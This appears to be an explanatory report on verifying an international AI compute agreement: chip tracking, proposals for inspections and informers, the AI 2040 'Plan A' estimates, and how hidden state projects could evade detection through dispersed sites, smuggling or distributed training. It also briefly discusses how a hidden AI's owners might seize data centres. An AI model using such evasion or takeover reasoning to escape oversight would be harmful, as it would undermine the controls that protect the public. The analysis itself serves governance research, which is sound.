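Sales records give a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden project. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and the others belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace most of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which is roughly the most a hidden cluster could contain.

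The limit is looser than it seems, because a chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has located the buildings that house only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for the largest buildings. A state-owned telecoms company could truthfully report owning 50,000 chips and keep them at an undeclared site. Smuggled chips, about 450,000 by Epoch AI's central estimates, could also account for nearly half of the missing million.

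This limit also applies only at one point in time. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, links to Epoch AI data in which global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that pace, capacity grows tenfold in under two years, and so does the largest possible hidden project if the untraced share stays the same.

### Proposals for verifying an agreement

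According to a United Nations advisory brief (2025), compute is one of the most promising things to verify. Several groups have worked out how a verification system might operate, and Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. The table shows three of them: Scher and Thiergart's catalogue of verification methods, a plan by Baker and colleagues with six layers of checks, and a draft agreement by Scher and others to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

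| Measure | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track chips from production | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect chip factories | Yes | No | No |
| Limit chip production | No | No | Yes |
| Move chips to monitored sites | No | No | Yes |
| Inspect suspicious sites on demand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search with satellites | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor electricity use | Yes | No | Yes |
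| Protect informers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intercept communications | Yes | Yes | No |
| Watch where AI researchers work | Yes | No | Yes |

The three overlap considerably, but the draft agreement goes furthest. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require owners to register any cluster of more than 16 H100e. At the speed assumed in the earlier table, a single cluster just small enough to avoid registration would need about five years to reach the training limit.

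The largest group of measures in the eight proposals covers activity inside declared data centres. These sites are easier to police because inspectors know where to go and can have the power cut off as a last resort. Location checks on individual chips would also help there by showing when a registered chip had left its site, but they can't reveal a chip that nobody registered. An inspection on demand requires someone to suspect the right building first, and the host government can delay the visit while it clears the building out.

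Informers may be the best chance of finding a small site, since insiders exposed some of the best-known secret nuclear programmes. Suppose 500 people know about a hidden data centre, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of revealing it. The project then has a 22% chance of exposure in its first year and a 92% chance within ten. If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 1 in 20,000, the ten-year figure falls to 22%. These numbers are invented, but the risk of exposure builds up over time, so it matters whether a hidden project needs one year or ten to achieve anything. A smaller site also has fewer possible informers, as well as less to see from above.

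### Why closing off supply limits a project that nobody finds

An agreement can restrict a hidden project without finding it. If all new chips go to monitored sites, the project has only the chips it hid at the start. Suppose it hid 500,000 H100e while the lawful total was 200 million. If the lawful total then doubles every year, it reaches 6.4 billion after five years, and the project's computing power falls from 0.25% of that total to less than 0.01%.

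Chip failures would reduce the hidden stock further, though perhaps not by much. At the measured replacement rate for Nvidia chips of 0.45% a year, about 489,000 of the 500,000 H100e would still work after five years. Some people, however, expect most chips to break within about that time.

The limit holds only if very few new chips leak out. If factories make 200 million H100e in the first year and 0.1% of them go missing, the hidden project gains 200,000 H100e, or 40% of its original stock. Untracked Chinese factories producing at the rate forecast for 2025 could also add as many as 200,000 H100e. The project would still grow even if an agency tracked 99.9% of new chips, which is far better than any agency did in the earlier cases.

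A hidden project's falling share of compute also matters less if lawful developers hold back. An agreement that stops them from building more capable models gives the project time to catch up, even if it has little compute. The main concern is then how fast the project could advance with the compute it has.

### The estimate behind Plan A

The most detailed public attempt to answer this accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal, called Plan A, that delays superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes the main steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move them all to data centres that each side can audit.

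Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because giant data centres are hard to hide and the remaining chips can be traced through the makers' customer records. In their summary of the 80,000 Hours interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) put the share of compute in large data centres that countries could declare at about 99%, and the initial cost of the verification equipment at under $10 billion.

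The analysis assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently. Its 80% interval for what China could hide without giving the United States unambiguous evidence is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. That is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, given a world total of 200 million at the start of 2029. The scenario uses about 500,000. Astral Codex Ten treats 1.5% of the world's compute as hidden, which is six times the scenario's figure and just above the top of that range.

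About half of the 200 million H100e in the scenario goes to AI research, 200 times what the hidden project has. Since compute drives much of AI progress, the project moves slowly. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that even a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than ten years to gain a decisive military advantage. The deal also restricts progress in algorithms, the methods for training and running models, because a spy could copy them for a hidden project. It allows lawful developers to improve their models mainly by adding compute, which spies can't copy.

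These figures are much more optimistic than anything researchers have achieved with public sources, from which they have traced 78% of chips to an owner. Two governments with full access to sales records and to each other's data centres would surely do better, but nobody knows whether they would reach 98.5%. The ten-year estimate is even weaker, because it concerns the progress of systems that don't exist yet. Members of the group disagreed about hidden projects while writing the scenario and remain very uncertain.

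A project of 500,000 H100e would also be hard to conceal as a whole. At 1 MW per 1,000 H100e, it would draw 500 MW, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor, though newer chips would need less. Suppose the government divided it among 50 sites and each had a 5% chance of being discovered in a year. The chance of at least one being discovered would be 92%, or 39% if the chance per site were 1%. Discovery of a single secret data centre would be enough to show that the government had broken the agreement, whereas a smuggling ring can survive the loss of one front company.

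### Whether a government would try, and what would follow

Critics of the Plan A analysis disagree about whether anyone would attempt a hidden project. Some argue that governments frightened enough to accept such a strict deal would be too frightened to build dangerous AI in secret, especially if they expected spies to find the project and bombers to attack it. Others reply that each side would still gain from having a slightly more capable AI than its rival. In their view, if both sides feared AI more, they would agree on a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to exceed it slightly.

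The scenario relies partly on a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could destroy much of the other's computing power, but would lose its own in return. This would give China a strong reason not to cheat, because hiding a few hundred thousand chips would put a far larger lawful stock at risk. In the nuclear cases, too, threats worked best on governments with a lot to lose.

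*Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that the threat would be believable. Radar can show that a country has launched missiles, but evidence of a secret AI project would probably consist of conflicting opinions from a panel of experts. The essay adds that the plan has no procedure for settling such a dispute before one side starts destroying data centres. That seems a serious gap, and most verification research has it too. Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detection and don't specify a response.

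China might also decline to sign. According to the same essay, American AI models are perhaps eight months ahead, and Beijing may expect to close that gap without letting foreign auditors into its data centres. Kokotajlo tells 80,000 Hours that the cooperation he has in mind is like that between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when the two planned together constantly while Soviet spies were stealing atomic secrets. Rodriguez and Cox report that he and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

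Another dispute is whether a hidden project would matter more in a world full of chips or in one that had dismantled its chip industry. If lawful developers have billions of H100e, a hidden 100,000 looks trivial. If everyone else has given up advanced chips, the same 100,000 could be the largest AI project on earth. But a smart enough hidden AI might be more dangerous in the world full of chips, because its owners could take over some of the lawful data centres and robot factories. In a world without those facilities, they would have to build their own industry where satellites could see it.

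### How falling compute needs bring other evaders back

All these limits depend on dangerous AI needing a lot of compute, and the amount it needs falls every year. RAND reports that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, a task that needs 10,000 H100e today would need 1,000 in a little over two years and 100 in about four and a half. The hardware would then fit in a shipping container instead of a data centre with conspicuous cooling towers.

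The cost would fall just as fast. At the reported Chinese price of an H200, 10,000 H100e cost about $270 million, which few organisations other than governments and large companies can spend in secret. A hundred cost $2.7 million, within reach of a university department or a criminal gang. Strict controls might leave a single state as the only evader, but cheaper training would then bring back many less skilled ones. Ordinary police work might catch a good share of them, but an agreement that depends on catching everyone would have failed. Astral Codex Ten accepts that deals of this kind become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI.

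Better algorithms also weaken the argument for closing off supply. At the historical rate of improvement, 500,000 H100e could do after four years what 32 million could do at the start. That rate may not fully apply, because the measurements end in 2023 and some improvements help only very large projects. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario, one participant attributes about 90% of algorithmic progress to scale, in which case small hidden projects would benefit much less.

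Distributed training could make the remaining chips harder to find by spreading them over many sites. Distance between chips normally slows training, but newer methods need far less communication between sites because each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites average their changes. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, and the memory at each site limits the model's size.

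*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer who uses only clusters too small to require registration under the draft agreement and links them over ordinary internet connections. The developer needed less than $2 million of hardware to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level the agreement would ban, and almost $4 billion to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which California regulates developers. The larger model was only as good as one that a single well-run data centre could have trained with about a fifth of the compute.

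The simulation extrapolates well beyond what anyone has done. The largest successful decentralised training run had reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The same article cites an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could commandeer in secret. Distributed training therefore seems a bigger threat to low limits than to high ones, at least for now.

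Rahman recommends registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed, since memory determines how large a model each site can hold. Other suggestions include tracking chips, examining companies' accounts and encouraging informers. Chip tracking should lose the least effectiveness as compute needs fall because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, it follows each chip individually and so doesn't depend on how many a violator needs. But their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards, which people own in enormous numbers, and tracking can't recover chips that disappeared before it began.

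A government could instead try to slow algorithmic progress. Plan A does this partly by limiting certain kinds of research, but it also requires AI companies to publish how they train their models so that others can check for dangerous practices. One critic in the discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario wants to restrict publication and let American and Chinese officials watch each other's laboratories. Another participant objects that if those laboratories discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know the method, and each could use it without the other finding out.
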